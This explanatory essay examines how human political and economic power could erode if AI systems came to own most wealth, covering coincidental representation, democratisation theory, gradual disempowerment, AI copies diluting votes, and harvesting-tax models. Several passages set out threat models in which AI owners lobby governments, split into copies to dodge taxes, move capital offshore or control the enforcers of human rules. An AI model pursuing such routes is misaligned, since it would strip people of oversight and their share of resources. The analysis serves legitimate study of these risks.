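The political scientist Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income people lose much less than this suggests. In one of his hypothetical cases, 72% of middle-income people and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both questions, but more people in each group support school spending. If politicians have time for only one change, they will choose schools whichever group they listen to. Enns calls this "coincidental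 representation".

Enns tested the idea on a slightly larger set of 1,836 questions Gilens had collected. The two groups were within 10 points of each other on 82% of them. On the other 18%, the proposals one group liked most still tended to be the ones the other liked most, with a correlation of 0.68. He then calculated how likely each of these disputed changes would have been if politicians had ignored the affluent and followed the middle just as closely. About two-thirds of the results fell within the margin of error of the original estimates.

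Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, instead counted how often each group got its way. Majorities of the rich and of the middle wanted the same outcome on about 90% of Gilens and Page's questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. That lead is narrow, but the rich are a small minority and would lose most of these disputes if every citizen had equal influence.

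Coincidental representation protects people only if the powerful happen to share their preferences. Affluent and middle-income Americans breathe the same air, fear the same diseases and often watch the same news. AIs that own wealth might share few of these interests with humans, especially once they compete with people for land and energy. Their disagreements with humans might be more like those between political parties than those between income groups. Enns found that the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by more than 10 points on 72% of questions. He estimated that policy in the early 2000s would have been much different if politicians had followed the Democrats instead of the Republicans.

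The American surveys show that a large majority can lose about half of its disputes with a richer minority under universal suffrage. They don't show which side would win if humans had all the votes and 1% of the wealth, and no other American data cover that case. The affluent people surveyed could vote and owned far less than 99% of the country, whereas AIs that owned the other 99% would have more money but no votes.

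Gilens also found a strong bias toward existing policy, which Enns confirmed. Even the most popular changes usually fail. The same bias would help people keep laws that already favour them, such as a rule that only humans may vote, but it would make new protections hard to pass.

The bias might only delay a patient opponent. If a proposal comes back every four years with a 45% chance of passing each time, it will more likely than not pass within about 5 years. If the chance is 18%, this takes about 14 years. An AI owner might be willing to wait that long for a law people could not easily repeal, such as one giving AI systems the vote.

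### Why elites share power

Economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson see democracy as the result of a bargain. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), a ruling elite faces a population that could revolt. It can use force, promise to share its wealth or give people the vote. A promise may not satisfy the crowd, because the elite can break it once everyone has gone home. The vote is a more believable concession, since it gives people lasting control over taxes. The elite therefore extends the vote when promises won't prevent a revolt and

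cost of redistribution under democracy < cost of repression

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, defended the Reform Act of 1832 in similar terms, as a way to prevent revolution.

Industrialisation changed both sides of this inequality. Voters can divide a landed estate more easily than a car factory, and a factory owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution. They also gained from educated workers and therefore from public schools. Repression also became harder, because workers who lived close together in cities could organise, strikes could halt long supply chains, and governments needed huge armies of ordinary men. The political scientist Carles Boix likewise links industrialisation to the birth of mass politics, through changes in where people lived, their work and their living standards.

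The researcher Ben Garfinkel applied the theory to AI in 2021. If machines do all the work, strikes no longer hurt the elite. If machines also fight and control crowds, the elite no longer needs conscripts and has less to fear from riots. Employers no longer benefit from public schools. People without wages depend on investments or transfers, so they may demand much more redistribution. Garfinkel suggested that democracy might be limited to a short period between industrialisation and automation. He noted that dictatorship has been the normal form of government for most of the five thousand years since states appeared. He thought a major decline in democracy was more likely than not, but said nobody could predict this with confidence.

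Garfinkel was thinking of a human elite. The same conflict could arise between human voters and AI owners, and dilution would make it sharper. Suppose voters impose a one-off levy on all wealth, human-owned and AI-owned, and divide the money equally among people. Then

human gain, as a share of all wealth = tax rate × (1 − human share)

| Human share before the levy | Human wealth after a 10% levy (before = 1) |
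|---|---|
| 95% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 1.1 |
| 26% | 1.3 |
| 4.5% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 10.9 |

AI owners lose 10% of their wealth in every row. When humans own nearly everything, the levy mostly takes money from humans and returns it to them. When humans own 1%, it makes them almost 11 times as rich. As the human share falls, voters have more reason to tax AI owners, who in turn have more reason to reduce voters' power.

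However, a modest settlement also becomes cheaper as the human share of wealth falls. Doubling human wealth takes a 35% levy on AI-owned wealth when humans own 26% of all wealth, but only a 1% levy when they own 1%. AI owners might gladly pay that to avoid a fight, but they would have to trust people not to vote for another levy the next year. Voters would have the same difficulty making believable promises that the elite has in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

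### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over large institutions without anyone planning it. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't function without them, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence gives people more influence than their deliberate actions do, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

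Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers, so human wants drive most demand and human effort provides most supply. Companies that let AI systems make decisions would outcompete those that insisted on close human supervision, so even reluctant managers would hand over control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome they call relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms while AI systems come to direct most resources. In a worse outcome, people can no longer afford necessities.

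Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. If people and AIs paid tax in proportion to their wealth, people's share of revenue would fall along with their share of wealth. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and can ignore citizens who pay little tax. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

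The comparison with oil is imperfect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can rely partly on oil income and still answer to voters. But a government that relied on taxes from AI owners would depend on taxpayers who, unlike oil, might both lobby ministers and threaten to leave the country.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas survived only if people believed them and passed them on. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most stories and arguments, an idea could survive and spread even if it harmed every human who held it. Human culture might still thrive on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the countries around them.

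People can try to use one institution to control another, for instance by having the state regulate companies, but companies can also influence the state. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both law and public opinion. Repairing one institution can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI owners and supports everyone else, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that depends less on them. If the state censors manipulative AI content to protect voters, it gains power over what they hear.

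In this scenario, elections could go on as normal. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Voters would rely on other AI systems to explain what the government was doing. People would keep all their formal rights, but those rights would give them less of a fair chance to influence government.

This account identifies ways people could lose influence, but it does not measure how strong each one is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. A war, a financial crisis or an alarming accident could interrupt that progress, and people who still had effective votes could use the interruption to change course. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the competitive pressure to automate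 would remain, because a country that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals.

### Power without work

Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy has to end when labour loses its value. They argue that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. Technology may spread the ability to do damage more widely even as it makes workers unnecessary. They hope that societies can turn this ability into a lawful say over laws and resources, without giving anyone enough power to destroy the world. They compare this to the way some people started going to the gym when the physical work that had kept them fit disappeared.

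If humans' share of wealth becomes very small, they could gain a great deal of bargaining power from being able to destroy even a small part of AI-owned wealth. When humans own 1% of all wealth, 2% of AI-owned wealth is worth about twice everything they have. If people could credibly threaten to destroy that 2%, the AIs that own it might do better to pay them a large sum than to risk the damage. The right to shut down machines would be one lawful form of this power.

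However, threats of destruction are a poor substitute for strikes. Strikers can return to work the next day, but sabotage destroys things that people may also need. Strikes require many people to agree, which usually keeps out extreme demands, whereas one person might be able to release a virus. AI owners could also spend money on better defences instead of concessions. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, the threat protects democracy only as long as disarming people costs more than sharing with them.

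Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to motivate hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The main obstacle would be that owners can move capital abroad, so countries would have to cooperate to tax it.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give a more familiar example. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. The payments continue because taxpayers enforce the system on one another. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him contribute. Trammell and Ho conclude that nothing in principle prevents a society from supporting unproductive people indefinitely,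 although they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee.

The elderly have several advantages that humans with a diluted share of wealth might lack. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. Americans aged 70 and over also own about 30% of household wealth, though they make up only about an eighth of the population. And nearly all younger voters have older relatives and expect to draw pensions themselves.

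Other groups lack some of these advantages. Children have no votes and almost no wealth, but governments spend heavily on schools. Their parents do vote, and children are future workers. Disabled people are a minority with below-average wealth, but anyone could become disabled. These cases suggest that a group can have political standing without votes or wealth if voters care about its members or might join it.

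Poor foreigners have none of this protection. They can't vote in rich countries, they own little there, and few taxpayers expect to become one of them. Rich countries give roughly 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. An AI that owns wealth might see humans more as distant foreigners than as ageing parents, because it would never expect to become human. It might still expect to become obsolete, and so want to protect the property of anyone who no longer works.

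Even this level of generosity could make people rich in absolute terms. In the first worked example, the economy is about 4,100 times larger after 38 years. If income grows as fast as wealth, 0.3% of total income would then be about 12 times humanity's income today, before allowing for higher land and energy prices. But aid budgets are easy to cut, because the recipients have no vote.

As long as only humans can vote, people would be in a stronger formal position than pensioners are today, who have to persuade younger voters to pay. In an economy where AI systems owned 99% of wealth, everyone who voted on a transfer would receive it, and most of those who paid for it would have no vote. The difficulty would be collecting the money. Today's tax collectors, judges and police are people who will one day draw pensions themselves. If AI systems did those jobs, human voters would depend on them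 to enforce taxes against other AI systems.

### Votes for copies

Human votes could also lose influence if AI systems gained votes of their own. This is separate from the dilution of wealth and could happen much faster. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to copy. If digital minds had the moral status of people and each received a vote, they could soon form an enormous majority and control transfers and the system of property rights.

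Suppose there is one AI voter for every thousand human voters, and the number of AI voters keeps doubling while the human electorate stays the same size. After n doublings,

human share of votes = 1 / (1 + 0.001 × 2^n)

Humans lose their majority after the number of AI copies doubles about 10 times, and hold less than 1% of the votes after 17 doublings. Seventeen doublings take 17 years if the number doubles every year, or less than a year and a half if it doubles every month. The supply of hardware would limit this growth, but a copy needs only enough computing power to exist and cast a vote.

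Companies have already been allowed to vote in a city referendum. In Newark, Delaware, in 2018, each company that owned property had one vote, and a property manager who controlled many such companies cast 31 votes. The city later changed its rules.

The two kinds of dilution need not happen together. If AI systems owned 99% of wealth but could not vote, humans would be a poor electorate facing rich outsiders. If each AI voter owned almost nothing, humans could hold 95% of all wealth and 1% of the votes, and would then be the rich minority that other voters wanted to tax. When a levy on all wealth pays the same amount to every voter, the earlier formula becomes

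human gain, as a share of all wealth = tax rate × (human share of votes − human share of wealth)

If people held 95% of wealth but only 1% of votes, a 10% levy would cost them about 9.9% of their wealth. Repeating the levy every year would cancel the 10% annual growth of human wealth in the first worked example. People could therefore lose wealth because they had lost votes, even if their assets earned the same return as AI-owned assets.

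Even without such a levy, equal benefits could become too small for humans to live on. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that goes to digital minds as well as humans. As the digital minds multiplied, each recipient's payment would fall toward what a digital mind needs to survive. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. On those figures, a payment that just kept a digital mind running for a month would sustain a human for about six hours.

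Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people would change the rules if humans could multiply as easily as AIs can. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside enough money for each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their voting power with their duplicates. Under that rule, an AI and its 1,000 copies would have one vote in total, so nobody could win an election by buying computers to run more copies.

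This rule depends on deciding what counts as a copy. An AI company could retrain each new system slightly, give it different memories and present it as a separate person. If each received a full vote, human votes would be diluted almost as quickly as before. But a strict rule might deny a vote to minds that are in fact distinct. Shulman and Bostrom warn that any special privilege for humans should be compared with past arguments for denying rights to other groups.

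They also propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold protections for humans. They note that most people already accept costly protections for minorities such as the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. With such a majority, humans might keep their property and privileges despite having few votes. Human safety would depend on whether those digital minds, and the successors they designed, kept the values people had given them.

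## Whether a falling human share is a loss

Suppose people stay comfortable, safe and able to pass the laws they want while AI systems come to own nearly everything. Whether people have then lost anything depends on what they wanted the wealth for.

Some ends are satiable, meaning that a finite amount of wealth is enough to achieve them. Once a person is healthy, well fed and warm, more money adds little. Other ends scale with resources. If someone wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, twice the wealth lets her bring about roughly twice as many.

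Whether a fixed amount of wealth is enough for comfort depends on how long the comfort has to last. Keeping one person comfortable for a year takes a fixed amount of energy. But the universe's usable energy will eventually run out, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's long-term prospects, notes that owning only a tiny share of resources limits how long a civilisation of a given size can last. People who wanted to live comfortably for as long as physics allows would last about half as long with half the energy.

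### Linear and logarithmic utility

Economists describe ends with utility functions, which give each level of wealth a score. Write c for human wealth, with today's level as 1.

linear utility = c

logarithmic utility = log₂(c)

With linear utility, every extra unit of wealth is worth the same, which fits an end that scales with wealth. If utility is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so an extra billion dollars matters less the richer people are. The logarithm never stops rising, though, so it fits a satiable end only roughly. A function with a ceiling fits better, such as 1 − 1/c, where c is wealth as a multiple of today's. Under that function, a tenfold increase in wealth gives people 90% of the utility they could ever gain from growing richer than they are today.

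After 38 years in the first worked example, humans own 1% of an economy about 4,100 times larger than today's.

| Utility | 95% of today's wealth | 1% of the larger economy | 95% of the larger economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 43 | 4,100 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 5.4 | 12 |
| With a ceiling | 0 | 0.977 | 0.9998 |

All three utility functions rank 1% of the larger economy above 95% of today's, because people end up 43 times richer. They differ in how much utility people lose by holding 1% of the larger economy instead of 95%. People lose 99% of the utility they could have had if utility is linear, and about 2% if it has a ceiling.

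Suppose people can either accept the 1% share for certain or try to keep 95% of the larger economy, with failure leaving them at today's wealth. Someone with linear utility should try if the chance of success is above 1%. Someone with logarithmic utility should try only if it is above 45%, and someone whose utility has a ceiling only if it is above 98%. People with satiable ends would therefore accept a tiny share rather than take more than a 2% risk of failure to keep a large one.

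The economist Charles Jones studied a harsher gamble, in which AI brings either great wealth or extinction. According to a summary quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), people with logarithmic utility might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility has a ceiling, even infinite consumption adds little, so people should accept far less risk unless AI also helps them live longer. For goals that can be fully met, safety therefore matters much more than a larger share of wealth.

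### When growth stops making up for the share

Someone with linear utility cares about the amount humans own, which is their share multiplied by total wealth. Suppose a law could keep the human share at 95% but would slow the economy. She would oppose the law if total wealth then grew only 20-fold, because people would be 20 times richer instead of 43 times richer without it, but she would support it if total wealth grew 100-fold.

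Her case for growth weakens if her goal depends on something in fixed supply. Happy lives need energy, and if the supply of energy is fixed, the amount humans can buy falls roughly in line with their share of wealth, no matter how rich they become.

It also weakens as the economy approaches physical limits. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could colonise about 4 billion galaxies. Once owners have claimed and developed all of them, total wealth can hardly grow, and linear utility depends only on humanity's final share.

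Faster growth would bring those resources into use sooner without adding much to them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the expansion of the universe makes about one five-billionth of it unreachable each year. A delay of 1,000 years would therefore put about one part in 5 million out of reach. A perfectly patient person with linear utility would accept that delay to raise humanity's final share from 1% to 1.000001%.

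If people's goals can be fully met with a limited amount of resources, a much smaller share would be enough. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, more than ten for each person alive. If humanity owned only that galaxy, it would have one four-billionth of the total.

### Who has scaling ends

Barnett doubts that most people care strongly about the distant future. Birth rates are falling worldwide, and political debate is mostly about the living. He also cites a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which found that people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly, though more of them did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. Some people may have scaling ends but rarely think about them, because nothing they do today affects other galaxies.

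Moral theories that look satiable can also turn out to keep placing value on additional resources. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that, under certain conditions, many theories that do not simply add up everyone's welfare reach the same conclusions as theories that do. Suppose someone cares only about average happiness, and a trillion digital minds already exist with a happiness of 50. Adding a billion people with a happiness of 60 raises the average by about 0.01, and adding 2 billion raises it by about 0.02. With so many minds already in existence, her utility is close to linear in the number of happy people she can add.

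People whose wants never run out have the most to lose from a falling share of wealth, but they are also the best placed to avoid it. Trammell argued on Patel's podcast that such owners save more, which helps them keep their share.

### AIs as heirs

The arguments above treat a loss to human ends as bad, but Barnett questions why human ends should come first. He co-founded Mechanize, the company where Assadi works, so he has a commercial interest in automation. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he writes that he would give AIs some control of the future even if they had different values, just as he would give it to human children who did not share all of his. He strongly disagrees with many humans but does not want to take away their legal rights. He thinks preferring "human values" to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

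Barnett thinks it would be wrong for AIs to take power by force, but probably good or at least neutral if they gained it through legal rights and voluntary trade. He would therefore accept a falling human share of wealth as long as AIs did not confiscate what humans own. Robin Hanson takes a similar view in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that people must leave their artificial descendants free to choose what they become.

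The comparison with children is imperfect because children usually inherit when their parents die, whereas AI owners would overtake people who are still alive. Children also share their parents' biology and much of their upbringing. Barnett answers that developers train AI systems largely on human data, so they will probably absorb human ideas about what is valuable. He accepts that an AI could understand those ideas without caring about them.

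Christiano thought comparing AI systems with corporations would be just as accurate as comparing them with children. People who picture AI systems as children imagine them spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art. He suggested they could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through it in pursuit of some strange kind of profit.

In 2014 Christiano had made the more basic objection that a cosmopolitan willingness to let machines own much of the future is itself a human preference. He saw no more reason to expect it automatically from machine intelligences than from bacteria, self-driving cars or corporations. New owners who lacked it might not extend the same tolerance to humans or to later kinds of AI. Someone who had supported the transfer out of tolerance could therefore come to regret it.

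Another critic asked Barnett whether he was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether the critic could have all his possessions. If people change their values to favour whoever ends up in control, any outcome becomes acceptable by definition. This objection is unfair to part of Barnett's position, since he opposes violent takeovers and would think it bad if AIs left many people destitute. It is a better reply to his prediction that his view will become more popular. Whoever controls the future will probably be glad to have that control, so later approval would be poor evidence that the transfer was good.

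### What AI owners would do with the wealth

Christiano also distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it would use resources well. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still do nothing worthwhile with the resources it controlled.

Barnett thinks advanced AI systems may well be conscious. He points out that octopuses and humans probably both are, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose independently in such different brains, it may not be rare. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy getting them, and Barnett sees no great moral difference between that wish and a person's wish for a luxury watch. He also expects people to spend most of their wealth on themselves. If so, human-owned wealth would create good lives mainly as a by-product, and AI-owned wealth might do the same.

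The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied under Barnett's post that nearly all the value would come from owners who deliberately tried to create it, because a computer designed to support good lives could produce far more value than one that happened to be conscious while doing other work. These owners could be a minority. If 10% of people wanted computing power for this purpose and the other 90% wanted status, the 90% might compete for land on Earth or the best-looking stars and sell their computing power cheaply.

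Someone who wants as many good lives as possible could quantify this disagreement by valuing wealth spent on creating good lives at 1 per unit and wealth that conscious owners spend on themselves at 0.01. The table shows the value of an economy in which humans own 1% of wealth, with the value of an equally large economy in which they own 95% set at 100.

| AI owners | Humans devote 10% of their wealth to creating good lives | Humans devote nothing to it |
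|---|---|---|
| Not conscious, create no good lives | 1 | 1 |
| Conscious, spend everything on themselves | 11 | 100 |
| Not conscious, devote 10% to good lives | 92 | 680 |
| Conscious, devote 20% to good lives | 180 | 1,040 |

If AI owners are not conscious and create no good lives, the loss is proportional to the fall in the human share, whatever people do with their own wealth. If AI owners are conscious but create no good lives, their consciousness makes up for the fall only if people would have spent everything on themselves. If AI owners are more generous than people, the fall is a gain. The table leaves out suffering. AI owners that did not care about suffering might create huge numbers of suffering minds as workers, and the value could then be negative.

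AI owners might also aim at good lives but have a different idea of what makes a life good. Greenblatt thinks this difference could easily make the same computing power a hundred times less valuable by his standards. If so, the 92 in the table falls to about 2.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the danger with a simple model in which humans hold 1,000 of a million possible sets of values, including Shah's own. If humans stay in control and each of their sets gets equal weight, Shah's gets one part in 1,000. If AI systems instead draw their values at random from the million, its expected share is one part in a million, because it will probably not be drawn.

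Barnett objected that each new human generation also draws new values. Utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare, hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AI systems, because he shares much more background with them. Barnett then suggested that creating good experiences, like building pyramids, is a simple idea that many civilisations might reach independently. If so, AI owners' values would be much closer to Shah's than randomly drawn values would be.

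Even limited agreement could make a small human share more valuable. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical good called "consensium", which everyone values no matter who pays for it. Suppose humanity is one of 100 equally rich owners. Each gains 1 from spending its wealth on its own project and 0.05 from each fortune spent on consensium. Nobody pays for consensium when acting alone. If all 100 agree to fund it, each gains 5, so humanity gets five times what it could have got by itself.

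Such an agreement requires owners to share some goals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that today's broad consensus on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy is a reason to expect only limited convergence in values. Owners who already had plenty of all three might want to use the rest of the universe in very different ways.

### Whether people should keep even 1%

An impartial view may require humans to give up even a small share of wealth. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that the resources needed to support one human might run millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic or morally superior. Supporting "legacy" humans could then come to look irresponsible. Shulman and Bostrom similarly consider the possibility that digital minds could have much stronger claims to resources than any human has. If such claims make it acceptable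 for the human share to fall to 1% of all wealth, they also seem to count against leaving humans that 1%.

Barnett can avoid this conclusion because he gives priority to people who are alive now or soon will be. He rejects theories in which more than 10^23 potential future people outweigh everyone alive, leaving the living with less than one part in 12 trillion of the total weight. On his view, a falling human share does little harm as long as living people become rich and stay safe. But he can't then use vast future populations of happy AIs to justify that fall, because they are potential beings too.

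People who are unsure whether a falling human share is a loss have a reason to keep their share for now. They could still give wealth to AI systems later, once they knew more about whether those systems were conscious and how they would use it, but if they gave it away now they might never get it back. Christiano used the same reasoning to argue for building AI that follows human wishes, even if some other AI would probably be a good successor. Barnett's main objection to waiting is that slower AI progress would delay medical advances, so more people would die. That objection applies to a rule protecting the human share only if the rule slows AI progress.

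## Guaranteeing an amount, a share, a resource or a vote

People who want to keep their options open need a way to hold on to what they have. A law could guarantee them a fixed real income, which rises only with prices, or a constant share of total wealth or income. It could reserve particular resources for them, such as an area of land or a quantity of energy. Or it could give them political rights that don't depend on wealth, above all the vote.

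To compare these guarantees, suppose that people in the first worked example lose everything they own and live on the guarantee alone, and that total income grows as fast as total wealth. As in the earlier calculations, collectors capture all the sunlight reaching Earth, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on energy, here 5%.

| Guarantee | Income after 38 years (today = 1) | Energy after 38 years (today's use = 1) | Energy after 64 years (today's use = 1) |
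|---|---|---|---|
| Today's real income | 1 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 1% of all income | 41 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 0.2 if rented out | 20 if kept | 20 if kept |
| The vote | Whatever voters can collect | Whatever voters can collect | Whatever voters can collect |

### A fixed amount

A fixed income costs the least to guarantee. After 38 years it takes about 0.02% of all income, so AI owners would gain little by ending it. But it gives people no part in growth. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and that owners of capital would have reason to lobby against tying it to growth.

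Tying the payment to consumer prices protects people only if the price index covers what they need. The index in the table tracks the prices of machine-made goods, so after 43 years the payment buys less energy than people use today. Promising fixed quantities instead would avoid this. To buy everyone today's amount of energy, the government would need one part in 20,000 of the economy's total spending on energy, however rich AI owners become, because a fixed amount of a scarce resource is a small fixed share of it.

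### A resource held in kind

If people own a resource and keep it, its price doesn't matter to them and they don't depend on a yearly payment. AI owners could stop such payments simply by not making them, but they would have to act to take a reserved field or solar array.

The income from such a reservation can be small for a long time. Renting out 0.1% of the sunlight would bring in only a fifth of today's income after 38 years, but almost 600 times today's income after 64 years, because energy would have become so expensive by then.

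A reserve set aside now might also hold the wrong assets. Strict settlement stopped British heirs from selling their land, but it left them holding farmland when railways were the better investment. If computers and robots turn out to be the scarce input, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a reserve of pasture will earn little. A fixed reserve also provides less per person if the population grows. At 1% growth a year, a reserve of 20 times today's energy would provide only today's amount per person after about 300 years.

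### A constant fraction

A constant fraction adjusts to growth automatically, but somebody has to collect it. Suppose the government takes a fixed percentage of AI-owned wealth every year and gives it to people, who invest it along with the rest of their wealth. AI owners go on investing as before. As long as the levy is smaller than the growth gap, the human share settles at

long-run human share = levy rate / growth gap

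The next table applies this to the first worked example, with people keeping their own wealth.

| Yearly levy on AI-owned wealth | Human share after 38 years | Human wealth after 38 years (start = 1) | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 43 | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 198 | 5% |
| 4% | 23% | 281 | 20% |
| 10% | 59% | 140 | 50% |
| 19% | 95% | 63 | 95% |

A levy of 19% would preserve the original human share of wealth, but it would leave people less than a quarter as rich as a levy of 4%. The higher levy moves more wealth from owners whose holdings grow 30% a year to owners whose holdings grow 10%, which slows the whole economy's growth to 11%. Over a longer period, the levy that made people richest would be below 4%. A government therefore has to decide whether to protect the human share or the amount people own before it can set the rate.

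### Consumption without ownership

People could receive a constant fraction of output even if they owned nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, model an economy in which an AI owns all the capital. Production uses no human labour, and people live entirely on revenue from a tax on the AI's capital. The government sets the tax to maximise human welfare and gives the AI's welfare no weight.

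Each year, K units of capital produce A·K units of output, which includes the capital left over at the end of the year. The AI spends part of this on its own goals, and the government can't tax that spending. The AI has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of γ, the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. Its best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − γ of output every year, whatever the tax rate, which leaves γA·K. The government takes a fraction τ of the remainder for people, and the rest becomes next year's capital:

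human consumption = τ·γA·K

next year's capital = (1 − τ)·γA·K

A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to tax later. If capital starts at K0, human consumption in year t is τ·γA·K0·((1 − τ)·γA)^t. People also have logarithmic utility, and their discount factor is β. Adding up their discounted utility over all future years gives

ln(τ·γA·K0) / (1 − β) + β·ln((1 − τ)·γA) / (1 − β)²

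This sum is highest when 1/τ = β / ((1 − β)(1 − τ)), which simplifies to

best tax rate = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best rate is 4%. This rate doesn't depend on how productive the capital is or how patient the AI is. Korinek and Lockwood call the government's choice an optimal harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest each year.

The tax falls on the whole stock of capital, not only on the year's return. In an example, Korinek and Lockwood set γA at 1.2, so 100 units of capital become 120 after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax takes 4.8 units, or about a quarter of the 20-unit gain. Capital and human consumption then grow about 15% a year, because 0.96 × 1.2 is 1.152. At that rate, human consumption increases tenfold in just over 16 years.

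The best rate is higher if people are less willing to wait. Economists measure this willingness with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. The general formula is

best tax rate = 1 − β^σ·(γA)^(σ − 1)

If σ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the rate is about 11%, and growth falls to about 7% a year. People know they will be much richer later, so they take more now. For nearly 14 years they consume more than they would under the 4% tax, and after that they consume less.

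Humans own 0% of all wealth throughout, but their consumption is always the same fraction of output, τ·γ. This is a little under 4% in the logarithmic version if the AI spends little on itself. The model has only one good, but a constant fraction would also help people buy scarce goods. If people accounted for 4% of all spending and spent the same share of their money on energy as AI systems did, they could buy 4% of Earth's sunlight, or 800 times today's energy use, and this amount would not shrink.

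When humans live on a tax on the AI's capital, the AI's patience also helps them, because a patient AI builds up more capital to tax. The effect was the opposite earlier, when humans and AI systems lived on separate fortunes and a patient AI's wealth outgrew that of humans.

All this depends on a government that can tax an AI that owns everything. The model shows how much tax to collect, but it assumes that the AI cannot hide or move its assets, lobby for a lower rate or refuse to pay. A real AI in that position would own the computers that the tax office runs on, and probably the robots that the police use.

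Korinek and Lockwood offer another reading, in which a government or non-profit organisation runs the AI for human benefit. The AI would spend nothing on its own goals and would devote about 4% of its resources to human consumption each year. No one would have to enforce these payments, but the arrangement would depend on someone building an AI that continued to make them.

Most existing taxes would miss the AI's wealth. A tax on human consumption doesn't cover resources that an AI reinvests or uses itself. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building on corporate income tax, which already applies to non-human entities. But firms can now deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital, and a harvesting tax would have to tax that return. A tax on AI services, or "token tax", would work for a while, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to become less effective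 because software will become abundant and nearly all income will go to the computers and robots that run it.

### Capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital to limit inequality among humans. They want richer owners to expect to pay a larger proportion of their wealth. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership become completely concentrated in the long run.

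They accept that the tax could slow long-run growth by reducing saving. A lower saving rate doesn't reduce long-run growth when growth comes mainly from labour-saving inventions, but it does in an automated economy, where capital can produce more capital without workers. They suggest taxing large inheritances especially, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves. An inheritance tax would not limit the wealth of AI owners, which need never die. An AI could also escape a progressive tax by dividing its fortune among thousands of copies, each below the threshold. It could not avoid a flat tax on all AI-owned wealth this way.

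Owners can avoid either kind of tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5%, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. At 100%, it takes less than a year. Fast depreciation speeds up the move, because owners can replace worn-out machines abroad. The processors used for AI lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the 5% to 10% that economists used to assume for capital in general.

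Factories that need no workers can go almost anywhere, including international waters and space, where no country could easily tax them. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few people, so larger countries can threaten them with sanctions. An automated haven might soon outgrow the rest of the world and threaten the countries that tried to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier for governments to monitor one another and keep their agreements.

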